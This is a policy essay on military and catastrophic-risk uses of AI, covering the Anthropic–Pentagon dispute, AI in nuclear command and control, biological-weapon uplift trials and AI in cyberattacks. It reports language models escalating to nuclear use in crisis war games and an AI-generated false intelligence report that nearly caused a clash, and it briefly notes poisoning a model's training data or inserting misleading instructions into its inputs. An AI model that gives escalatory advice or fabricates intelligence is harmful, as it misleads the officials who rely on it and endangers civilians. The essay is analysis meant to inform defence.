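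Logistics is a better place for the military to start using AI, because a truck sent to the wrong depot can turn round and every delivery gives evidence of how well the system works. Critics and supporters also both have reason to want testing, since an unreliable weapon endangers the army that uses it. The Brennan Center warns that hasty adoption could leave the military with ineffective and unsafe systems, as well as harm civilians.

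### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a dispute broke out over whether a company that supplies AI to the military may limit how the military uses it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

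On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The company refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

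Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered AI not yet reliable enough for them. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company's chief executive accepts that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argues that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

The department feared that a supplier with such views might interfere with a military operation. Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change its models and to its exchange with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's use in the Venezuelan operation. A Palantir executive had taken the exchange as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had discussed only routine technical matters.

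Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban, so it had to rely on the department to keep the contract. The department could not inspect the reasons for Claude's behaviour. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of every large AI model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

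FAS uses the dispute as an example of what can happen when the people who build a system and the people who use it work for different organisations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But a supplier knows its product's faults, and a careful buyer would want to be warned if the product is unfit for some purpose. A private contract is also a weak restraint, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

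The courts have so far reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no real basis for fearing sabotage. She also blocked the government-wide ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's other designation, under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly.

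Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. It also held that good intentions made no difference under the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, suppliers will have a reason to keep quiet about their products' weaknesses, and the military will know even less about the systems it buys.

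The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

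## Nuclear weapons and AI

The United States has more than 3,700 nuclear weapons and controls them through NC3, a collection of over 250 programs for nuclear command, control and communications. NC3 has to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that nobody can use them otherwise. These aims conflict because a system that responds more readily to a real attack may also respond more readily to a false alarm. FAS's two nuclear workshops, which led to the memos of June 2025 and March 2026, examined how AI might affect this balance.

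### From the first warning to the launch order

Warning of a missile attack starts with satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile in flight. Computers already do much of this work. In a paper for the second workshop, Austin Long of MIT, who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff, suggests that AI could compare the sensor readings with records of past launches and with intelligence on whether an enemy's forces are on alert. The paper appears in the March memo from the Federation of American Scientists. However, a model may misclassify, with high confidence, an event that resembles nothing in the records. American forces already use older, rule-based AI to combine warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation's June memo.

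Officers then have to assess what the signals mean. AI could combine satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence reports faster than any staff, but the wording of its alerts would matter. In a paper for the first workshop, Jon Wolfsthal compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same event. Analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already use machine learning to sort the satellite images on which much American targeting depends. FAS could not tell from public reports whether any part of NC3 uses generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images.

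The president's reference material for the decision itself is in a binder known as the Black Book. Long imagines a tablet replacing it in small steps. The tablet would first show the same pages, then add links to databases, then information the president seems to want but has not asked for, and finally recommended courses of action. Each change looks modest, but the last version is an AI adviser on nuclear war. To stop this drift, FAS proposes "firebreaks", rules that would require new tests and approval before a tool could be used for a more dangerous job.

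Finally, the order has to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews, perhaps after an attack has destroyed part of the network. AI could find new routes for the messages. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officers at a 2025 symposium discussed using AI to support NC3. Long also describes a more ambitious system that would reassign targets during an attack. If a missile failed at launch, the program would check whether another missile could replace it without leaving that second missile's target uncovered. A country with such a system might need fewer weapons, but Long places the system at the risky end of the range because software would redesign a nuclear attack already under way.

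Outside NC3, the United States already uses AI to help maintain its warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Long thinks AI could also speed up warhead design, but mainly for countries with plenty of data from past nuclear tests. It is therefore unlikely to help a new country get nuclear weapons. China may be an exception. It has the money and computers but far less test data than the United States or Russia, and could advance quickly if it obtained more.

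### Where the workshops agreed

Participants in both workshops were comfortable with using AI for maintenance but opposed giving it launch authority. Those at the first workshop concluded that AI is safest where there is plenty of real data, success is easy to measure and people have time to check the results, none of which is true in a nuclear crisis.

They agreed less about the uses in between. Participants at the first workshop put planning among the riskier uses, because AI would need accurate data about an enemy's forces and intentions. Long puts it among the safer ones, arguing that better image analysis may reduce the risk of mistakes like the accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The first workshop's participants considered early warning a low-stakes use, but those at the second feared that AI might make errors more likely. Some of this disagreement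 is probably about what "AI" means. The first group had in mind rule-based programs that merge data, and grew more worried when the discussion turned to generative models.

Some participants at the first workshop hoped that faster AI analysis would give a president longer to think, while others expected it to make everyone decide faster. A panellist at the second workshop argued that delay is valuable because diplomats can use it to calm a crisis. The June memo adds that AI is only one way to gain time. For instance, a president who relied on submarines to retaliate, and had no plan to launch before enemy warheads landed, would have hours to decide instead of minutes. Participants knew of no official American guidance for comparing AI with such alternatives.

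### How AI could unsettle a nuclear balance

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong reason to strike first or escalate in a crisis. It depends partly on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after an attack. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance that none survives is about one in 40,000. If AI raises the attacker's success rate to 99 per cent, only one missile survives on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. (Both results assume that the attacker's failures are independent.)

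A modest improvement in tracking could therefore leave the country without a deterrent. Its leaders might plan to fire early in a crisis, even if they only suspected that the attacker had such a system. At the first workshop, China experts discussed this fear as one possible reason for the country's growing arsenal. They also noted that China could use AI to hide its missiles better.

*Converging Risks* focuses on what leaders believe and do during a crisis. It describes four mechanisms: misread signals, less time to decide, escalation from one field of conflict to another, and irreversible actions. An invented case shows how they could combine. A fault in one country's monitoring software makes part of the border disappear from its screens. Analysts cannot trace the cause inside the model, so they mistake it for enemy jamming. The generals assume the enemy's software is as fast as theirs,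 so they skip a second check and bomb the radar station they blame for the jamming. The enemy uses that station to watch for nuclear missiles as well as aircraft, so it concludes that a nuclear attack may be coming and disperses its own missiles. An hour later the analysts find the fault, but the radar is gone, its crew are dead, and neither leader wants to back down in public.

FAS considers the loss of time the most important of the four. The other three all occurred in crises long before AI, but FAS argues that AI makes them harder to manage. It does not estimate how much harder.

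The closest thing to a real example came in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, when an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with a language model, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). That title overstates the evidence, since nobody knows how China would have responded to an interception. But the case does show how a false signal from one conflict, produced in ordinary intelligence work rather than by a launch system, nearly caused a clash with a different, nuclear-armed country.

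### Would an AI adviser have helped Petrov?

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rockets.

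An AI adviser might have reached the same answer with less strain by comparing the satellite's view with the radar data and the position of the sun, and noting that the bright spots did not behave like rockets. Long has this sort of improvement in mind when he argues that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from today's partly automated systems.

But Oko had been on duty for only about a year, so a model would have had few examples of this rare reflection to learn from and might have made the same mistake as the system it was meant to check. If its inputs had also included political intelligence, as Long suggests, they would have shown that Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, which would have made an American attack seem more likely. A modern language model could easily have produced Petrov's argument about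 the five missiles. It could just as easily have produced the argument that the five were meant to kill the Soviet leadership before the main attack, and Petrov would then have had to reject a plausible explanation as well as an alarm.

Long's comparison also leaves out how often officers believe false alarms. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year and officers believe one in 100 of them, so they are fooled once a century. AI then cuts false alarms to one every ten years, but the officers have learned to trust the system and believe one in five. They are now fooled once every 50 years, so the more accurate system is twice as dangerous. In this example, AI would reduce the danger only if the share of false alarms that officers believe rose less than tenfold. Automation bias makes this hard to guarantee, and officers would get less practice at doubting the system as false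 alarms became rarer.

FAS treats Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, as proof that a person can overrule a machine and as a warning that few would. One case cannot show how many people would. No one knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched if he had reported an attack, because other people would still have had to agree.

### Language models in crisis games

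Researchers have had language models play national leaders in a crisis to find out what advice AI might give. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, the director of a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Most of the five commercially available models she used tended to escalate. Those models are now several generations old.

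In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave way. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research body, similarly writes that models in simulated crises "reduced violence at the margins" but never chose peace.

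The rules of a game can produce part of such a result. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises a crisis game in which random accidents sometimes made a player's move more violent, but never less, and the opponent was not told it was an accident. This rule inflates the number of games that end in all-out nuclear war. It cannot explain why the models approached nuclear war at all, since the accidents began only after a game had reached the nuclear threshold.

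A more general objection is that a model playing a leader has no real population at risk and may treat the crisis as the strategy game it is. People did not play the same games, so Payne's 95 per cent figure also has no baseline. It is therefore a poor guide to what a government would do, or even to what a model would recommend if officers asked it about a real crisis.

The games still matter because some officers want advice from AI models. Schneider has heard senior commanders ask for something that could draw on the results of war games in a real crisis, according to Futurism. A tendency to recommend escalation would be a serious fault in a model advising them, even if a person made every decision. In its June memo, FAS raises the related worry that developers may train models on invented nuclear crises, perhaps written by other models, because real ones are so rare. Any bias in the invented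 crises would then pass into the advice.

### Better information or better judgement

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could contribute to such a war by overwhelming leaders with information and speeding up escalation, even if the information is accurate. For example, AI might correctly detect that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official might see this as possible preparation for an attack.

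Slovic and Lin's main evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and spare American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of a different group told it would kill 2 million. They call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

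When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but the share who chose either strike rose to 40 per cent. The smaller strike apparently looked moderate by comparison. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the objection to simulated leaders applies here too. Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that AI models are uniquely willing to use nuclear weapons.

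Long and other optimists see nuclear danger largely as a problem of information, which AI can improve. Slovic and Lin see it as a problem of judgement that better information will not fix. Each side is right about a different part of NC3. Petrov needed to know whether missiles were coming, and better data would have settled the question. The survey participants had all the facts, but their answers changed with the list of options. Long expects AI to help planners write new nuclear options during a crisis, and he recognises that this could make the decision harder. The survey suggests that a longer list could make some nuclear strike look reasonable. The case for AI is therefore stronger in warning than in planning, provided that officers keep enough time and independence to doubt its output.

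AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes a position close to Slovic and Lin's. It predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war soon and argues that the danger comes from people. Others put more weight on the loss of human control. In July 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican warned that AI was rapidly eroding that control (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, *AI for peace*, 2026).

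AI could also help governments check whether others are keeping arms control agreements, for example by sorting satellite images of missile bases. There is now less to check because New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, five days before the second workshop. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Image analysis can count silos and bombers but cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, which is why inspectors used to visit. Software that locates mobile missiles for counting can also be used to target them.

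### The promise that people will decide

The United States, Britain, France and China have stated that people should control nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch, though the agreement is not binding. Russia has made no such commitment, although FAS sees signs that its officials hold similar views. The US defence act for 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

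These promises concern the final decision to launch. A government could keep them while software detected an attack, classified it as real, chose the targets and recommended a response, leaving the president a few minutes to approve. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired general Jack Shanahan, warns that agreement about launches distracts from this problem. Shanahan fears that AI throughout the system will give leaders false confidence in their knowledge.

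Some governments may also have reasons to break the promise. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimetr. Once switched on, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions were met. Long attributes the system to Soviet leaders' distrust of their own officers and their lack of a clear line of succession. A dictator who is afraid to name a successor or delegate authority to a commander, as a democracy can, might prefer a program that imitates his own decisions. In 2024, two American analysts argued that the United States needs a "dead hand" of its own.

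Outsiders would struggle to catch a government that broke its promise. In his paper for the second workshop, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points out, like Kapoor and Narayanan, that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to measure. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air, but some officials in Washington still doubted the evidence. A change to launch software leaves no such trace, and no government would let a rival read the software, because the rival might learn how to disable it. Even if inspectors confirmed that an officer had to press a button, they would not know whether he ever questioned what the screen showed.

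The promises still have some value. They give officers and legislators grounds to object when someone proposes more automation, and they have few drawbacks. But they do little to reassure a rival who assumes the worst, and the number of rivals has grown. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that China's build-up is turning a contest between two nuclear powers into a less stable one between three.

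More specific commitments would be easier to trust. Governments could explain how they confirm a warning before acting on it, or agree never to treat a single model's output as confirmation. Rivals could not fully check these commitments either, but they could question one another about the details and compare the answers with what they see in exercises. Participants at the second workshop also mentioned stronger crisis communications between governments. One advantage of a hotline is that both sides can test it whenever they like.

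## Biological weapons and AI

Biological weapons, like AI, have no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to measure. Laboratories use much the same equipment to make vaccines, and microbes multiply by themselves. The 1972 convention that bans these weapons does not provide for routine inspections. The main protection against biological terrorism has been that the weapons are hard to make. In a paper for the project's biology workshop, Hamza Chaudhry of FLI notes that most attempts by non-state groups failed because acquiring, growing and weaponising microbes was too complex.

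According to *Converging Risks*, AI can "meaningfully reduce informational constraints", but significant barriers remain in laboratory work, tacit knowledge and materials. Tacit knowledge is skill gained through practice that is hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Organisation is also a barrier. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed and it turned to nerve gas.

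A hypothetical project with five stages shows what the claim implies. If a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each stage, independent of the others, one novice in 32 completes the project. If two of the stages depend only on information and AI guarantees success at both, one in eight completes it. That is four times as many, but seven in eight still fail, at stages where better information would not help them.

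### Two kinds of tool

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more successful a person is with AI than without it. The person without AI can still use books and the internet, which already contain much of the dangerous knowledge. The same uplift can sound large or small depending on how a researcher reports it. For example, a rise in the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent is both a gain of two percentage points and a tripling.

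General language models answer questions, suggest plans and help to find out why an experiment failed. They help novices most. Biological design tools are specialised programs that learn from biological data, for example to predict the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which has greatly helped drug research. Design tools mainly help experts, because their output is of little use without a laboratory to test it in. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls design tools "a different threat surface" from language models.

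The two kinds of tool are starting to merge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly run several biological tools together, for tasks ranging from planning an experiment to directing automated equipment. A novice could then benefit from a design tool without understanding it. Chaudhry raises a similar worry about cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order online. Only some of these laboratories screen orders for dangerous work. If such services became cheap and capable, laboratory skill would be much less of a barrier, so the project's claim holds only for the way most laboratories work now.

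### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

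Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and supplied the laboratory and materials, but the participants had to work out the methods without guidance.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. AI may have helped with this task, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

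The models were poor at analysing DNA sequences, and a novice may not have been able to recognise their mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos demonstrate physical technique. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

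The effect looks much larger in computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. With AI, novices often came close to human experts or beat them. The contrast with the laboratory trial fits the project's claim that AI mainly lowers the information barrier. Written tests also may not measure the ability to do laboratory work.

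### How much a null result can show

The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If one novice in twenty succeeds without AI, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to one in ten.

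The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this model after there were too few successes for the planned analysis, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a planned test would have given.

Even a modest uplift could matter if AI also leads more people to try. Everyone in the trial had already agreed to attempt the work. Outside the trial, if AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubled the number of attempts, there would be 2.8 times as many successes. People in the AI group started tasks more often, which is a small sign that such an effect is possible.

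Sceptics reply that forecasts of harm have repeatedly exceeded what studies found. In 2023 and 2024 the research organisation RAND had teams plan imaginary biological attacks, and experts found no significant difference between the plans made with language models and those made with the internet alone. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a "mild uplift", which was not statistically significant. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 27 per cent of the AI group, or about 21 people, to complete the core tasks, but only four did.

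The sceptics are right about that record, but the forecasters mainly misjudged how difficult the work was. They expected 12 per cent of people without AI to succeed, so they thought AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial shows that they badly overestimated novices, but not whether they also overestimated AI.

Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than many biologists assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work to build a bomb. One determined man's success in chemistry is weak evidence of how often people would succeed in biology. But the trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the participants without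 AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher.

The models in the trial are also old by now. Most date from the first half of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' biology memo warns against assuming either that impressive answers lead to real ability or that today's obstacles will last. The trial is good evidence that AI had not made novices generally capable by the summer of 2025, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

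### What AI could do for experts

Experts are harder to study than novices. There are few of them, and they differ in what they know. They would pass most standard tasks without help, which leaves little room to measure any improvement from AI. The most important task to study is developing a new weapon, but no ethics board would approve an experiment in which scientists tried it. Researchers therefore have to judge the danger by examining the tools themselves or by testing safer substitute tasks.

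RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took the first approach in their Global Risk Index of 2025. They assessed 57 advanced biological tools for potential misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 red (high concern) and 15 amber (needing a closer look). Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a virus escape immunity, and such predictions are also useful to vaccine designers.

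Nearly half the tools were rated red or amber. The index covered only the most advanced tools, so this share cannot be extended to all biological software. The ratings also do not measure uplift, because they describe what a tool might do and not what an expert achieved with it. RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static and is building an online observatory to track new tools continuously, with public summaries and more detailed results for governments.

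AI companies judge their own models, and Anthropic does so using two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of this kind. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached only CB-1, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

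In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model, too, as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The trial found little effect, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's view that its models could help people make known weapons. Anthropic was judging models about a year newer, and it had in mind people with some technical background. It was also deciding when to take precautions, which requires less certainty than a scientific finding. A company might exaggerate its models' abilities to impress investors, but this judgement also makes Anthropic's product less useful. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable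 5, the version on general sale, hands users over to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

Outsiders can check little of this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on tests that require much human work. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than May 2026. Slow tests are a problem when a company releases several models a year. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model has reduced. This would fit the project's claim, because a model might remove one obstacle and leave the rest in place.

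### Screening, access and detection

Participants at the project's workshop thought that governments could reduce the danger without first settling how large it is. They favoured several layers of defence, in the AI models, in the supply of biological materials and in public health. These layers are less likely to share a weakness than similar safeguards would be, since a person who tricks a chatbot must still deal with a supplier. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August RAND report that took a similar view. The report offered nine strategies and called the risk "potentially catastrophic yet manageable".

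The supply of DNA is one of the most promising places to intervene, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. Companies make DNA to order, and the price per unit of sequence has fallen from about $10 in 2000 to less than 10 cents. Many voluntarily check orders against databases of dangerous sequences. A 2024 federal framework tied screening to research funding, which puts pressure on suppliers but does not bind customers who pay privately.

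Screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, a customer has used. But it looks only for what is already in the database, and Oliver Stephenson warns in his paper for the workshop that AI may increasingly design dangerous sequences that do not resemble any known threat. The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests examining the customer as well as the order. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for "adaptive" screening, and Pannu (2025) asked for legislation to govern gene synthesis in testimony to a congressional committee. A law would also help companies that already screen, which now risk losing customers to cheaper rivals that do not.

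Managed access means giving the more dangerous abilities only to people with a legitimate need for them. The biology memo suggests that developers match the level of access to the risk and watch for unusual use. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* calls on international partners to develop and share best practices for safeguards on AI in biology through a global platform. Anthropic already limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Under managed access, some honest researchers will face delays or refusals. The approach also fails for any tool whose developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Pannu also proposes controls on the most sensitive biological data, which could keep a dangerous ability out of future tools but would not remove it from tools that already have it.

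If prevention fails, early detection can still save many lives. In the worst case described in *Converging Risks*, AI lets attackers develop and spread an agent faster than health services can identify it. AI could speed up defenders too, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants funding for AI that detects outbreaks, helps develop treatments and traces where a microbe came from. But detection has disappointed before. Harmless natural microbes often set off the sensors that the US government's BioWatch programme put in cities to detect an attack.

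Real attacks are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber them. Suppose a network gives two false alarms a year and a real attack comes once in 50 years. Officials would see about 100 false alarms for every real one and would learn to ignore the alarms. Ordinary disease surveillance has an advantage because natural outbreaks give its staff regular practice and show whether it works. It would also be worth paying for even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon.

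### The proposal for a single biosecurity agency

No American agency has detecting and preventing biological threats as its main job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity*, a paper by Sam Weiss Evans, starts from this problem. It was published on 29 June 2026, a month after the project ended, and sets out a framework for a new federal agency covering all of biosafety and biosecurity. This goes further than the January memo, which suggested that the executive branch consolidate and coordinate its responsibilities for AI and biology.

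Evans describes the present system as a "whoops then fix" cycle. Something goes wrong, and the government gives the task to whichever office is most convenient and does little to check whether the solution works. After decades of this, responsibility is scattered across dozens of agencies. Each notices mainly the problems its existing tools can address, which Evans compares to searching under a streetlight because it is easiest to look there. By this account, better sequence screening would still leave other routes from a digital design to a living organism without proper oversight.

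DNA screening is his main example. Basic oversight has taken two decades, and he thinks a single agency could have introduced screening in 18 months and, within two years, a trial system for companies to report suspicious orders without fear of blame. These figures are guesses about an agency that does not exist, and they leave out the time needed to create it. A merger could also distract the staff who do the work now, and a single agency might develop a blind spot that separate agencies would not share.

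Evans makes the stronger argument about the existing system, since two decades is a long time to spend on a measure with such wide support. The case for a new agency is less certain. One section of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, takes a cautious approach by requiring the White House to identify gaps in oversight and opportunities to consolidate it, and then draw up a plan. Congress could make DNA screening compulsory without waiting for that plan.

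## Cyberattacks and AI

Cyberattacks consist mostly of writing code and messages, which language models do well. A novice with good advice about biological viruses still has to learn laboratory work, but cyberattacks have no comparable stage, so any effect of AI on global risk ought to show up early in them.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' cyber memo, the fifty or so specialists who met in July 2025 thought attackers were using AI mainly to get better at what they already did. Criminals still relied on phishing (messages that trick people into giving something away), stolen passwords and known software flaws. One participant said criminals make plenty of money without AI, so they have little reason to build new tools.

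### What the participants expected

The participants expected defenders to use AI to repair flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, so attackers would turn to deceiving people with forged voices, videos and messages. But the participants thought organisations would be slow to adopt AI for defence, even where it worked. Analysts already receive more alerts than they can read, regulated firms have to explain their decisions, and new tools are expensive to connect to old systems.

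The memo puts much of the blame on incentives. For example, if a breach would cost a firm $1 million and its customers $9 million, a $200,000 measure that cut the chance of it by ten percentage points would save the firm $100,000 on average and the customers $900,000. The firm would lose money by buying the measure, even though the firm and its customers together would gain. If the law made the firm pay for its customers' losses, the firm would save $1 million on average by spending the $200,000.

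Besides liability rules of this kind, the memo's options include public funding for defensive AI, mandatory tests of a model's hacking ability before release, and emergency plans for attacks by AI agents, which are faster than the human attackers existing plans are designed for.

In one of the three preparatory papers, Oliver Stephenson considered the worst cases. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, 30 lines of code shook a 27-ton diesel generator to pieces. He also pointed out that AI models are themselves targets. If a power company used a model to schedule maintenance, an attacker might corrupt its training data or insert misleading instructions into its inputs. He suggested that governments encourage the use of several suppliers to limit the damage from a flaw in any one model. He added that the most extreme forecasts assumed abilities far beyond those of 2025 models.

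### Which stages of an attack AI speeds up

Stephenson's other paper explains the "kill chain", a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker scouts the target, prepares malicious code, delivers it, uses a flaw to get in, installs something that lets him return, sets up remote control, and finally steals or damages whatever he came for. In 2025 AI helped most with scouting, finding flaws and writing convincing messages. It was much worse at completing a long plan.

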